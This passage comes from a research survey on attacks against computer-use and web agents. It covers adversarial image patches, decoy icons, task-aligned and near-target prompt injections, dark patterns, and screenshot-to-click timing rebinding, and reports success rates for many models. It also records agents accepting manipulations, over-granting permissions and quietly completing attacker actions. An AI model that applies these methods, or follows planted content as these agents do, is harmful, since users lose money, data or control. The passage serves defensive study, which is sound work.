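The same method can move a click. Many models write screen coordinates one digit at a time, so a wrong first digit in a three-digit coordinate shifts the click by at least a tenth of the screen's width or height. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) exploited this by giving the leading digits the most weight in the search. With ε at 16, they moved the click onto another element of their choice in 44.86% of cases for the open model OS-Atlas and 62.67% for UGround, also an open model. But they altered the entire screenshot, which a seller cannot do.

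### Why a screen is harder than a photograph

Someone who attacks an image classifier usually controls the whole image, but the seller of a cartridge controls only a small part of a page. The shop decides where that part appears and what surrounds it. The harness may also shrink the screenshot before the model receives it, or draw numbered boxes over the buttons. The seller doesn't know the user's exact request either. If the seller wants the agent to click on the seller's own product, the coordinates of that click also depend on where the shop places the listing.

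The attacker therefore has to find one δ that works across many situations c, each with its own layout, neighbouring content, request and history:

maximise the average over c of log π(a* | q_c, o_c(x + δ), h_c), with the same bound on δ.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) made agents running Llama 3.2 Vision execute a harmful program by placing altered patches in a desktop background and in a social media post. Each patch covered about a seventh of the screen. Patches computed for one screen worked every time on that screen but never on a new one. Patches computed for 12 screens and 12 tasks together worked on new screens and tasks in 75% to 90% of attempts, even with the model's random sampling at its normal level. The new screens were not very different, though. Desktop icons changed places, but the patch stayed where it was, and the altered post always came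 first in the feed.

### Training on pages that change

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, varied the surroundings much more. In their attack, Chameleon, a language model turns a real site's code into an empty template. A program fills the template with items from a collection that averages more than 5,000 per site, and puts the attacker's image in a different place each time. Another language model writes a plausible user request for each page. Chameleon then searches for δ over this stream of simulated pages.

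Chameleon also tries to stop the rest of the page from distracting the model. Models of this type compute attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next piece of output. Chameleon adds a penalty equal to the average attention outside the attacker's image divided by the average attention inside it, so the search favours changes that shift the model's attention towards the image.

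An attack counted as successful only if the agent opened the exact web address chosen by the attacker. Averaged over simulated versions of six shopping, social media and music sites, Chameleon succeeded on 26.2% of pages against UI-TARS, 32.6% against OS-Atlas, 16.6% against Qwen2-VL and 50.1% against LLaVA-1.5, all open models. The method of Aichberger and colleagues succeeded on between 5.8% and 11.1% in the same test. Chameleon may owe part of its lead to the simulator, which produced both its training pages and the test pages, though with different content. The simulation contributed more than the attention penalty, since success against OS-Atlas fell from 32.6% to 16.7% when 100 hand-collected screenshots replaced the simulated training pages, but only to 28.0% without the penalty.

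It is less certain that these images look harmless. Chameleon allowed changes of up to 32 levels, which Zhang, Li and colleagues describe as imperceptible. But they objected to adding random noise to uploaded images as a defence, because noise of only 8 levels visibly spoils a photograph. Computed changes don't look the same as random noise, but a limit four times as large doesn't guarantee that people will notice nothing.

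Most of these tests used single screenshots. Zhang, Li and colleagues also let UI-TARS control a browser on a local copy of NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming site, and asked it to open the first recommended playlist. The agent opened the playlist when the home page showed the original picture, but went straight to the attacker's promotional site when the altered picture replaced it. This shows that the attack can work on a running agent, but it is one case on a static copy and gives no success rate.

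### From the model's output to damage on the computer

*AgentHijack*, by Liu, Sun and colleagues (September 2026), measured how often an image attack changes something on the computer, beyond changing the model's output. (It is unrelated to the study of ordinary interface corruptions mentioned earlier, which has the same name.) The researchers placed a 700 by 500 pixel patch, with pixel values altered by up to 32 levels, on a project page they controlled and on a copy of a Chinese programming site. The patch was meant to make the agent open a terminal (a window for typed commands) and enter a harmful command. The 15 goals included copying a private key, deleting a folder of course notes and stopping a security service.

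Liu and colleagues tested five open models on 120 cases each, combining these goals with two pages and four harmless user tasks. They measured success at three levels: whether the model produced the target text, whether the harness recognised it as the intended action, and whether the computer's state changed as the attacker wanted.

| Model | Target text (%) | Parsed action (%) | System effect (%) |
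|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All 600 cases | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

The attack never achieved its goal against UI-TARS-1.5, although that model looks the most vulnerable in the first column. The agent clicked in the wrong places and drifted off the task. Aguvis often produced malformed commands, EvoCUA kept inspecting the page instead of acting, and the Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task. Some of the drop after the first column may instead come from different test conditions. The first column appears to count target text on saved screenshots, whereas the later levels required a live page, with its own rendering and compression.

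In one successful run, the agent copied the file for the attacker and then installed the program the user had asked for, so a user who checked only the installation would have seen nothing wrong. The set-up made the attack easier, though, because all four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, and the patch had only to add a command to similar work. The attacker's goal in Chameleon required only one action, which may be why Chameleon could hijack an older UI-TARS model in a running browser.

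The patch also depended on its position. In a separate check, it produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at the trained position and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. This makes the attack more practical for someone who runs a web page and can fix an image in place than for a seller, who can't control where an image appears in a shop's search results.

### Shifting the choice between products

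A dishonest seller only needs the agent to keep choosing their T-shirt when a user asks it to buy one. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) describes PRAC, an attack designed to do this. The attacker controls one of five product photographs and may change each colour value in it by at most 8 levels. Seip and Hein expect people to notice nothing or, at most, to think the picture is of poor quality.

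Chameleon uses attention as an aid in producing a fixed action. PRAC works on attention alone, which avoids having to know where the agent should click. The search maximises the average of

log (attention to the seller's picture / attention to the whole screenshot)

over the words in which the model explains its choice, over the parts of the model that respond to images, over all five positions, and over changing sets of competing products. In Qwen3-VL, the seller's picture originally received 7.3% of the attention given to the screenshot, close to its 6.7% share of the page's area. After the change it received 20.4%.

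Across four open models and several ways of instructing the agent, agents chose the altered product 83.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the original photograph. With a visible label telling the agent to choose the product, the rate was only 35.5%. However, the shop displayed no prices and every product fitted the request, so the models had little else to base their choice on. A second test site, for booking accommodation, showed eight listings with prices and ratings. There, agents chose the altered listing 50.5% of the time on average, up from 11.2%. The rate was 89.4% for Qwen3-VL but only 25.5% for GLM-4.6V.

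This manipulation would be hard to spot from the agent's behaviour. The user asked for a T-shirt and got one, and the agent would have picked that shirt about a fifth of the time anyway.

Ordinary image processing is a larger obstacle. When Seip and Hein saved the altered screens as JPEG files at a common quality setting, the selection rate fell to between 19% and 28%, roughly what an unaltered product gets. When they included the compression in the search, the rate recovered to between 32% and 53%. Ran and Zhao found that compression or blurring reduced the success rate of their targeted attack to below 5%, though they did not try to adapt the attack. A seller would therefore want to know how the shop processes uploads, and could find out by uploading a picture and downloading it again.

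### Are these black-box attacks?

Most of these attacks, including Chameleon, AgentHijack, PRAC and the patches of Aichberger and colleagues, were computed with the weights of the model under attack rather than through queries alone. An attacker who knows nothing about the user may still have complete knowledge of the model.

An older experiment is a partial exception. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) attacked web agents built on closed models such as GPT-4o by changing one product image by up to 16 levels, and succeeded in up to 67% of cases. But these agents used a separate, openly published model to describe images in words. The attack used that model's weights to make it produce a false description, which the closed model then acted on. An agent that sends screenshots straight to its main model does not have this weakness.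 For agents whose closed model described the images itself, Wu and colleagues computed the change on substitutes, several versions of CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with text, and succeeded in 19% of cases.

The table shows how well each attack transferred.

| Attack | Weights the attacker used | Result on other open models | Result on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, false descriptions | The agent's open image-describing model | Not applicable | Up to 67% |
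| Wu and colleagues, substitutes | Several CLIP models | No effect in a re-test by Seip and Hein | 19% |
| Aichberger and colleagues | The victim's | Failed on a Llama model left out of the search | Not tested |
| Chameleon | The victim's | Some success between related models, such as 14.1% and 19.2%; 0.0% to or from LLaVA | Not tested |
| MissClick | The victim's | 3.4% and 8.7% for chosen targets | Not tested |
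| AgentHijack | The victim's | Not reported | Not tested |
| PRAC | The victim's, or those of three open models together | Almost unchanged on three of four customised versions | No clear effect on two models |

In a direct test of PRAC on closed models, Seip and Hein computed one image for three open models at once, a common way to improve transfer, and tried it on two small commercial models. Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite chose the altered product in about 25% of trials, compared with 21% to 24% for the original. GPT-5.4-nano chose the altered product in 18% to 19% of trials, slightly less often than the original.

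The attack more immediately threatens companies that build their agents on open models, because an image computed on the base model often works on a customised version too. On three of the four customised versions that Seip and Hein tested, the selection rate stayed within three percentage points of the original model's. On the fourth, whose responses differed more from the original's, the rate fell to between 35% and 58%, still well above chance.

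Computed images can also fool closed models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, using images computed without access to their weights. In these studies, an attack succeeds if the model describes the altered picture as if it were a different one chosen by the attacker. The success rate depends heavily on how closely the description has to match. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% for Claude 4.6, while *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which used a different attack and a strict similarity threshold, reports between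 12% and 15% for models of that generation.

These tests gave the model a whole image to describe, while a seller's photograph fills only a small part of a screenshot and has to change what the agent does. Still, a seller might do better by making the model misread what a photograph shows than by trying to control the agent's clicks. An agent that mistook an incompatible cartridge for the right one could buy it while faithfully following the user's instructions. Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack was an early attempt at this kind of deception, and its 19% result came from agents that are now two years old.

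## How can an attacker exploit the way an agent chooses its actions?

In a decision failure, the agent reads the screen correctly but its decision policy still selects the attacker's action. For example, the agent may understand that a sentence in a review comes from a stranger and follow it anyway. In a perception failure, the agent misreads the screen and acts sensibly on the mistake, as when it misreads a seller's photograph and buys an incompatible cartridge. Clicking the wrong spot after choosing the right button is also a perception failure. Better vision would prevent the agent from misreading the photograph, but not from following the instruction in the review.

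The agents' written reasoning sometimes shows which kind of failure occurred. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* recorded whether agents noticed a manipulative design separately from whether they avoided it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 both remarked that a box for sharing the user's information was already ticked, but left it ticked. Claude also noticed that a shop had slipped a duplicate item into the basket, but went on to the checkout anyway. Of the people who did that task on their own, 70% corrected the basket. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide, though, since a model can be influenced by something it never mentions.

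### Decoy icons

In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) attacked the agent's perception without giving it any instructions. They pasted ordinary icons onto screenshots so that a model told to click one control would click somewhere else. Each icon is harmless in itself, so it contains nothing for a safety filter to flag.

The search for good decoys uses the model's clicks but not its weights. A second AI model, the editor, receives the screenshot, the instruction for that step and the position of the correct control. It proposes a set of up to three icons, with a description and screen position for each. For each icon, a program finds the closest match in a large collection of real icons from phones, websites and desktop software, and pastes it into the screenshot. The program rejects icons that cover the correct control or look too much like it. The search tries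 three such sets per round for up to five rounds. If all three fail, it keeps the most promising set, judged mainly by how far it moved the click, and adds more icons to it.

Yang and colleagues tested 19 models on a pool of 885 screenshots, leaving out any that a model got wrong before they added icons. When they chose icons by searching against UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, that model missed the correct control on 33.0% of screenshots, compared with about 7.6% for icons chosen and placed at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most robust model in the main comparison, missed on 22.2%, compared with about 3.2% for random icons. It clicked on a decoy on 15.3%. Searching against a different open model gave results within about two percentage points for each of the nine models compared, so the attacker doesn't need access to the model under attack.

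The attack counted as successful on a screenshot if any of up to 15 altered versions worked. After the first round of three versions, the success rate against Claude was 7.0%. The attacker also knew which control was correct and could place icons anywhere near it, which a website's operator could do but a seller or reviewer could not. Each test was a single click on a still image, whereas a running agent might notice that it had landed on the wrong page and go back.

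### Useful habits that an attacker can exploit

Attacks on an agent's decisions often exploit behaviour that helps it on harmless pages, such as putting completion of the task first. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, agents that had recognised a manipulation often left it in place when removing it would have taken extra steps. An attacker can therefore make the harmful choice the default on the shortest route to the goal, so that the agent accepts it by not changing it.

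Agents also tend to accept stated prerequisites. Real websites do require people to log in, accept terms or confirm an address, so an agent that refused every such demand would be of little use. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) reports that all the injections in RedTeamCUA, an existing set of attack tests, present one action as a prerequisite for another. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) cites earlier attacks that got agents to enter the user's password on the attacker's page by presenting a login as a prerequisite.

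Agents trust prominent or recommended options more than they should. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of a simulated shop's results. Before the move, agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Agents had already found the product in most runs, so greater visibility explains only a small part of the change. The slot mainly affected how they judged the product.

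Attackers can also exploit an agent's habit of recovering from errors. When a step fails, a good agent tries a different route, so an attacker can stage the failure and supply the route. The evidence for this is less direct. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six kinds of manipulative design and found that obstruction, which makes the user's preferred route harder, worked best. It steered the six agents tested in 86% to 100% of runs, compared with 44% for people. But the experiment doesn't show whether the agents gave in because they were looking for a way around the obstacle or because the other path was shorter.

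### An unrelated command and a lure that fits the task

Suppose one reviewer of the printer cartridge adds a sentence telling AI agents to forward the user's latest emails to a certain address. Another reviewer falsely writes that the cartridge no longer works in recent printers and that buyers need the seller's more expensive model. Each reviewer controls one paragraph of the page. Forwarding emails has nothing to do with buying ink, but the false review is about compatibility, which the agent opened the page to check.

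According to *AgentLAB* (2026), agents typically detect commands like the first reviewer's and reject them as irrelevant. The paper therefore tests attacks that link the harmful action to the user's task through intermediate steps. For example, if the user wants to add a calendar entry, planted text first gives the agent a reason to search the mailbox, and the search then gives it a reason to send an email. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes a simpler version, the task-aligned injection, which is disguised as a helpful suggestion, a system notice or a refinement of the request.

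*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) planted text in the plan of a web agent called Agent-E to measure how much more often an attack succeeds when the text fits the task. On tasks that asked for an opinion, task-aligned text succeeded in 94.7% of cases and a direct insertion in 70.7%. On factual tasks, the figures were 18.7% and 0%. An attacker who can only post a review could not write into an agent's plan, so these rates are weak evidence about attacks through web pages. Still, the comparison suggests that a lure is less effective when the task has a checkable answer.

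*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* varied the persuasion more systematically, on copies of six well-known websites. It combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 lures. Each lure paired a known method of manipulating language models with a principle from the psychology of persuasion, such as authority, scarcity or social proof (the claim that others have done the same). An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a button or link that led to the attacker's site. In 2025, attacks succeeded in 25% of runs on average across six models, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

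Small changes to the lures greatly changed how often attacks succeeded. In a controlled comparison on the email site, three models clicked buttons in 46% to 66% of cases but text links in only 6% to 9%. Naming the user's task in the lure, for example by writing "the event details" instead of "this content", raised the average success rate from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. This result comes from only two tasks. Of the five manipulation methods, commands to ignore previous instructions accounted for the smallest share of successful attacks (11.6%).

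Those six models are now old, and newer ones engaged with planted web content far less often in the tests by Huang and colleagues described earlier. Part of this improvement may come from newer models recognising the wording of old attacks. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* removed an emphatic call for attention from the start of the RedTeamCUA injections because safety-trained models were using it to identify the text as an attack.

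### Near-target injection

A model can also do well in such tests by rejecting commands that plainly abandon the user's task, while still accepting commands that slightly change the right answer. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this possibility with "near-target" injections, which ask for something that closely resembles the correct result but is wrong or harmful.

In one of Gong and colleagues' banking tasks, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50 to an account. The attacker puts text in the subject line of an incoming transfer, which the agent reads during the task. In a conventional attack, the attacker would ask the agent to change the user's password. In a near-target attack, the attacker asks for the same payment to start one day late, which is incorrect, or for a payment of 51, which Gong and colleagues class as harmful because it takes extra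 money.

They produced such attacks in quantity by giving a language model the user's request, the surrounding content and the correct next step. The model proposed altered versions of that step, each with an instruction meant to make the agent take it. Further checks removed altered steps that were acceptable or that the agent's tools could not carry out. Three experts reviewed a sample of the remaining agent attacks and confirmed that 98.0% of the targets classed as incorrect were incorrect and 92.0% of those classed as harmful were harmful. Every model received the same attacks, and nobody adapted them after a failure.

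The comparison used the fixed malicious goals from AgentDojo, an established set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The table gives the percentage success rate for a single attempt, then the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Fixed target | Near-target, incorrect | Near-target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7 / 1.5 | 3.4 / 7.5 | 1.4 / 2.8 |
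| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0 / 1.5 | 5.4 / 10.9 | 2.1 / 4.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 6.2 / 16.4 | 3.5 / 8.3 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6 / 1.6 | 9.6 / 21.5 | 2.2 / 5.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7 / 4.4 | 13.1 / 27.6 | 5.7 / 12.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 / 2.3 | 13.7 / 32.4 | 2.1 / 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2 / 5.9 | 16.4 / 32.2 | 4.2 / 8.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol followed fixed targets in 0.8% of single attempts but took near-target incorrect actions in 13.7%. The corresponding rates were 0.7% and 3.4% for Claude Opus 5. Even Meta-SecAlign, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection, had rates of 1.6% and 9.6%. The harmful versions succeeded much less often than the incorrect ones, so the models may notice a harmful change more readily than a mere error. That difference limits what an attacker can gain, because many errors, such as a payment that starts a day late, benefit nobody.

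The two kinds of attack had to meet different standards on AgentDojo. A near-target attack that required an action succeeded if the agent made the specified call with the right details, whereas a fixed-target attack had to change the state of the simulated environment. This could explain some of the gap, but not all of it, because a similar gap appeared in question answering, summarising and other text tasks, where the same AI judge assessed both kinds of attack. In those tasks, the success rate for single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.1% for fixed-target attacks and 15.9% for near-target attacks. Against Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.8% and 7.6%.

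The ranking of the models is less certain because GPT-5.6 Sol ran with reasoning switched off, while Claude ran with a low level of reasoning. Gong and colleagues also point out that they let the attacker's goal vary. An attacker who wants the user's password gains nothing from a wrong date, so the results do not show that near-target wording would help an attacker with one fixed goal.

These agents receive text from a program and respond by calling a named function, so they never have to read a screen, find a button or decide whether a dialog is genuine. The experiment therefore tests their decisions fairly cleanly, and a GUI agent built on the same model probably has the same weakness. But the percentages do not apply to GUI agents, which can fail to complete an attack by operating the interface badly, can encounter a confirmation step, and see far more material from outsiders. The best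 support from actual screens is the email result of Cao and colleagues, whose agent attempted a malicious request far more often when the user had asked for replies than when the user had asked for a summary.

### Dark patterns

Lures can also consist entirely of layout, defaults and timing. Designers call these dark patterns, which *SusBench* (2025) defines as manipulative designs that mislead users into choices that go against their interests and intentions. Examples include a pre-selected subscription and a countdown that rushes the buyer. Most dark patterns were used against people long before agents existed. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) notes that both website owners and advertisers can add them.

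Cuvin and colleagues tested agents on 600 generated web tasks and 100 taken from real sites, each containing one dark pattern that the agent could avoid. On the generated tasks, the patterns steered agents in 60% to 79% of runs, compared with 31% for people. When the researchers removed the patterns from the same pages, no agent produced the unwanted outcome. Agents were especially susceptible to social proof, which steered them in 60% to 94% of runs but steered people in only 18%.

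*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* found the opposite for social proof, scarcity, urgency and shaming, which all six of its agents avoided. However, it used only one website for each pattern, and its agents often avoided the manipulation without mentioning it, by taking the first reasonable option. Such an agent would fail if the manipulative option came first. The larger set of tasks is better evidence of how susceptible agents were in 2025.

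Cuvin and colleagues also concluded that more capable models are easier to manipulate. Dark patterns steered the smallest of four Qwen2.5-VL models in 38.5% of runs and the largest in 73.7%. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more raised its rate from 37.6% to 71.2%. In one run with little reasoning allowed, it dismissed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer as marketing and chose a different air fryer. In another run of the same task with much more reasoning allowed, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a possible sign of quality and chose the advertised air fryer. But the smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks. In at least about half of its runs, it neither completed the task nor was steered by the dark pattern, so its lower rate may largely reflect incompetence.

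Newer results suggest the opposite. Li and colleagues built nine simulated marketplaces with eight commercial steering mechanisms, including sponsored placement, preferential ranking, urgency cues and drip pricing, which reveals part of the cost only later in the purchase. Each request had one best product. Across five model families, agents bought it in 78.6% of runs with the mechanisms off and 17.3% with all of them on. On the general shopping site under steering, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% with a lot, while GPT-5 never bought it with little reasoning.

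More reasoning did not help in a larger shop with 2,112 products per task. Without steering, GPT-5.6 Sol at its high reasoning setting found the best product in 90.0% of runs. In all 50 runs with steering, it missed the best product and bought an acceptable one from the first of 88 pages of results. Stopping at a good enough option makes sense if the first page is a fair sample of the shop's products, but here the shop controlled which products appeared there.

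Defaults can also lead an agent to grant more access than a task needs. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks, such as choosing a photo or sharing a location, that required granting a permission. The agent could grant the minimum access needed, grant broader access, or refuse. With a neutral design, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the minimum in 88% of cases. When the page highlighted and pre-selected the broader permission, the model chose the minimum in only 40% of cases. It still completed every task, so a user who checked only whether the task succeeded would not have noticed the extra access.

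Asking GPT-6 Luna to work out the minimum permission and check its choice raised the rate to 98%. The page was the same, so the model must already have been able to read the options but chosen wrongly among them. The same request helped a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, much less, raising its rate from 12% to 26%. It did not help GPT-6 Luna on tasks that needed two permissions, where the rate stayed at 80%.

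### Where does persuasion become manipulation?

Cuvin and colleagues distinguish dark patterns from advertising by intent to deceive. Advertisers also want to change what people buy, but law and convention restrict deceptive methods. But intent is hard to judge from a web page. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary design can be difficult to tell from unlawful manipulation, and honest sites routinely highlight one permission or select it in advance.

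A shop's truthfulness is easier to check than its intent, but it also doesn't settle whether the shop is attacking the agent. In Li and colleagues' marketplaces, every price and product detail was accurate, and the agent could find all of them before paying. They do not call this an attack, because a shop can work exactly as designed while favouring products that are worse for a particular user. But they note that regulators restrict some of these practices, such as drip pricing, because the overall impression can mislead even when each statement is true.

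A sponsored slot or a pre-selected option contains no injected instructions for a filter to detect. The second reviewer's false claim about compatibility looks like any other product advice, and a filter would need information about printers to catch it. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) tests an even subtler kind of steering, in which only the presentation of a chart changes while the workflow and available actions stay the same. Blocking everything that might influence a purchase would block most of the shop, including the reviews and ratings the agent needs.

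Under the earlier definition, an attack must lead to an outcome that the user did not ask for and would not accept. This works well for precise requests. If the user wants the cheapest cartridge that fits and the agent buys a more expensive sponsored one, the steering has defeated the request, whatever the shop intended. The definition works poorly for a vague request such as "a nice T-shirt", where the altered product photographs shift the agent's preference between shirts that the user would accept.

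Agents may also fill the gaps in a request arbitrarily. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop, and changed only their order. Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-listed preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. If the order of preferences can decide a purchase, there may be no stable preference, whether the user's or the agent's, to use as a baseline for measuring how much a seller's persuasion changed the choice.

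## What can change between the screenshot and the click?

Almost anything on the screen can change, because most software doesn't wait for the agent. The harness takes a screenshot, the model processes it for several seconds, and the harness then clicks a position that may hold something else by then. An attacker who changes the screen during this check-to-use gap can change what the click hits without misleading the agent about what it saw or persuading it of anything.

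Suppose the agent has found the right cartridge and wants to press "Add to basket". With timings from *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Wenpeng Xu's study of desktop agents (April 2026), the step might go like this:

- **0 seconds:** The harness takes the screenshot, which shows the button.
- **1 second:** An advertisement finishes loading and pushes the button down the page. The advertisement's own button now occupies the old position.
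- **6.5 seconds:** The model returns the coordinates it read from the screenshot, and the harness clicks there.
- **Afterwards:** The next screenshot shows the advertiser's site.

Xu measured the gap between the screenshot and the click on ten ordinary desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu used a one-second delay in the attacks described below.

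### When a change becomes a vulnerability

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a formal condition. Let s_c be the state of the page when the harness observes it and s_u its state when the action takes effect. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable if

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The second part of the definition is the important one, because a blinking cursor changes the state but not the target of the click. The word "value" also matters, because a shop can raise a price while the order button stays where it is. Xu's definition is narrower. It requires an element controlled by the attacker to occupy the clicked position, which excludes price changes and accidents. Neither definition includes harm, so a change that meets one of them is an attack in the sense used earlier only if it also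 raises the chance of an outcome the attacker wants.

Even a perfectly accurate model would still be vulnerable to changes made after the screenshot. Two runs could have the same task, history and screenshot, but in one nothing changes afterwards, while in the other an advertisement moves the button a second later. The decision policy π(a | q, o, h) receives the same inputs in both runs, so it assigns each action the same probability in both. The runs differ only in T, the software's response to the action. A better model can't detect a later change from the screenshot, but it can help by answering faster or by avoiding untrusted software.

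Programmers know this problem from file systems, where they call it a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. A privileged program checks that a user may open a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the name point to a different file. A file name isn't a fixed reference to a file, just as a screen position isn't a fixed reference to a button. Operating systems let the program prevent this by keeping a reference to the file itself instead of its name, or by checking and opening the file in a single operation.

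Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, applied the idea to GUI agents. They asked OpenAI's Operator to enter a blog, and its click on the visible button triggered a simulated payment through a hidden form. OpenAI has since added mitigations. The button and the hidden form were already aligned when the agent took its screenshot, so the attack did not need anything to change before the click. Studies from 2026 tested the effect of timing.

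### Action rebinding on Android

Yi Qian, Kunwei Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, showed how one phone app can use an agent to operate another, an attack they call action rebinding. (This is not the similarly titled study of written refusals and tool calls described earlier.) The user asks the agent to do something in the attacker's app, which looks harmless, for example a notes app with an ordinary button for creating a note. Once the agent has taken its screenshot, the app brings a shopping app to the front, with the purchase button in the same position. When the agent taps to create the note, it makes a purchase instead.

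The attacker's app needs no permission to make purchases or send text messages, because it never does either. Android normally lets one app open another, and it delivers a tap to whatever is at that position on the screen. The agent has the power to tap in every app, and the shopping app treats its tap as authorized. The attacker's app also contains nothing obviously malicious, and none of the 67 scanners on the malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged it.

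The attacker has to know where the target button will be and how long the agent usually takes between the screenshot and the click. Qian and colleagues assume that the attacker measures both beforehand on a similar phone. The average gap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task, but was fairly stable for each agent. The app can therefore switch screens after a fixed delay, without observing the agent's reasoning.

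The researchers tested six open-source agents on 15 malicious tasks, including sending a text message, installing an app and deleting files. Single rebound actions succeeded 100% of the time. The attack worked in 80 of the 90 combinations of agent and task, and in two of the other ten, the agent couldn't perform the task at all. The results table shows only whether each agent completed the attack, not how reliably the longer attacks worked.

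Longer attacks require the agent to return to the attacker's app so that the app can redirect another tap. Agents often do this unprompted. When an agent lands in the wrong app, it treats this as an error and goes back to try again. Three of the five agents tested for this always returned, and the other two did so in 45.7% of cases. Compared with the obstruction tests, this is more direct evidence that attackers can exploit an agent's habit of recovering from errors. Restricting an agent to approved apps made the problem worse, because the agent then returned to the attacker's app by the quickest route.

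Confirmation dialogs stopped the attack much more often, because the agent takes a new screenshot before responding. The agents approved a deletion in only 1 of 60 trials after an unrelated opening screen, but in 34 of 60 after the attacker's app displayed a plausible reason for deleting files. With that reason shown, approvals ranged from 3 of 10 for two agents to 10 of 10 for AutoGLM. The attack then depends on more than timing, because the agent sees the dialog and still approves the deletion.

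Extra reasoning or a pause added for safety can widen the gap, because both happen after the harness takes the screenshot. Qian and colleagues make this argument but did not measure the effect separately. The argument also applies to human approval. If the user takes 30 seconds to approve a click and the harness then executes it without checking the screen again, the gap grows by 30 seconds. When a model plans several actions from one screenshot, the gap is longer for the later actions.

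### Changes on web pages

An attacker on the web needs no installed app, only a page that the agent visits. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they built and five on real websites. The cases cover three kinds of change:

- **Interface:** A subscription pop-up covers the intended button, or a rotating banner moves on to another offer.
- **Data:** A ticket goes from $500 to $700 after the agent has read the price, although the user set a limit of $600.
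- **Expiry:** A one-time password becomes invalid before the agent submits it.

Seven agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, resisted all five interface changes but failed in the other nine cases. These three identify page elements instead of giving coordinates, so a click follows its target if the layout shifts and usually fails harmlessly if the target disappears. Identifying elements doesn't help when a price changes, because the agent still clicks the right button.

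These results show how widespread the exposure is more clearly than how dangerous it is, because Jiang and colleagues counted any mismatch as a success, whether or not an attacker would gain from it. An expired password, for example, mostly wastes the agent's time. On the real websites, the researchers counted it as a success when an agent reported an outdated Bitcoin price.

Naming an element is also risky, because the agent may rely on an outdated description of the page. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) tested a strict check that eliminated hijacks through stale elements, but it also blocked 59% to 77% of the actions where the screenshot and the page structure disagreed.

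### Changes on the desktop

Xu's attacker already runs a program on the user's desktop with the user's ordinary privileges, which gives the attacker much more power than controlling a web page would. Such a program can often delete the user's files directly, so the agent is most useful to the attacker when the attack needs a click in a protected or logged-in application. The attacks changed the screen one second after the screenshot. The table shows the percentage of 45 trials in which the attacker received the click.

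| Change during the gap | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new window covers the whole screen | 66.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| A hidden window appears over the target button | 100.0 | 57.8 | 0.0 |
| An invisible layer covers the web page | 100.0 | 91.1 | 100.0 |

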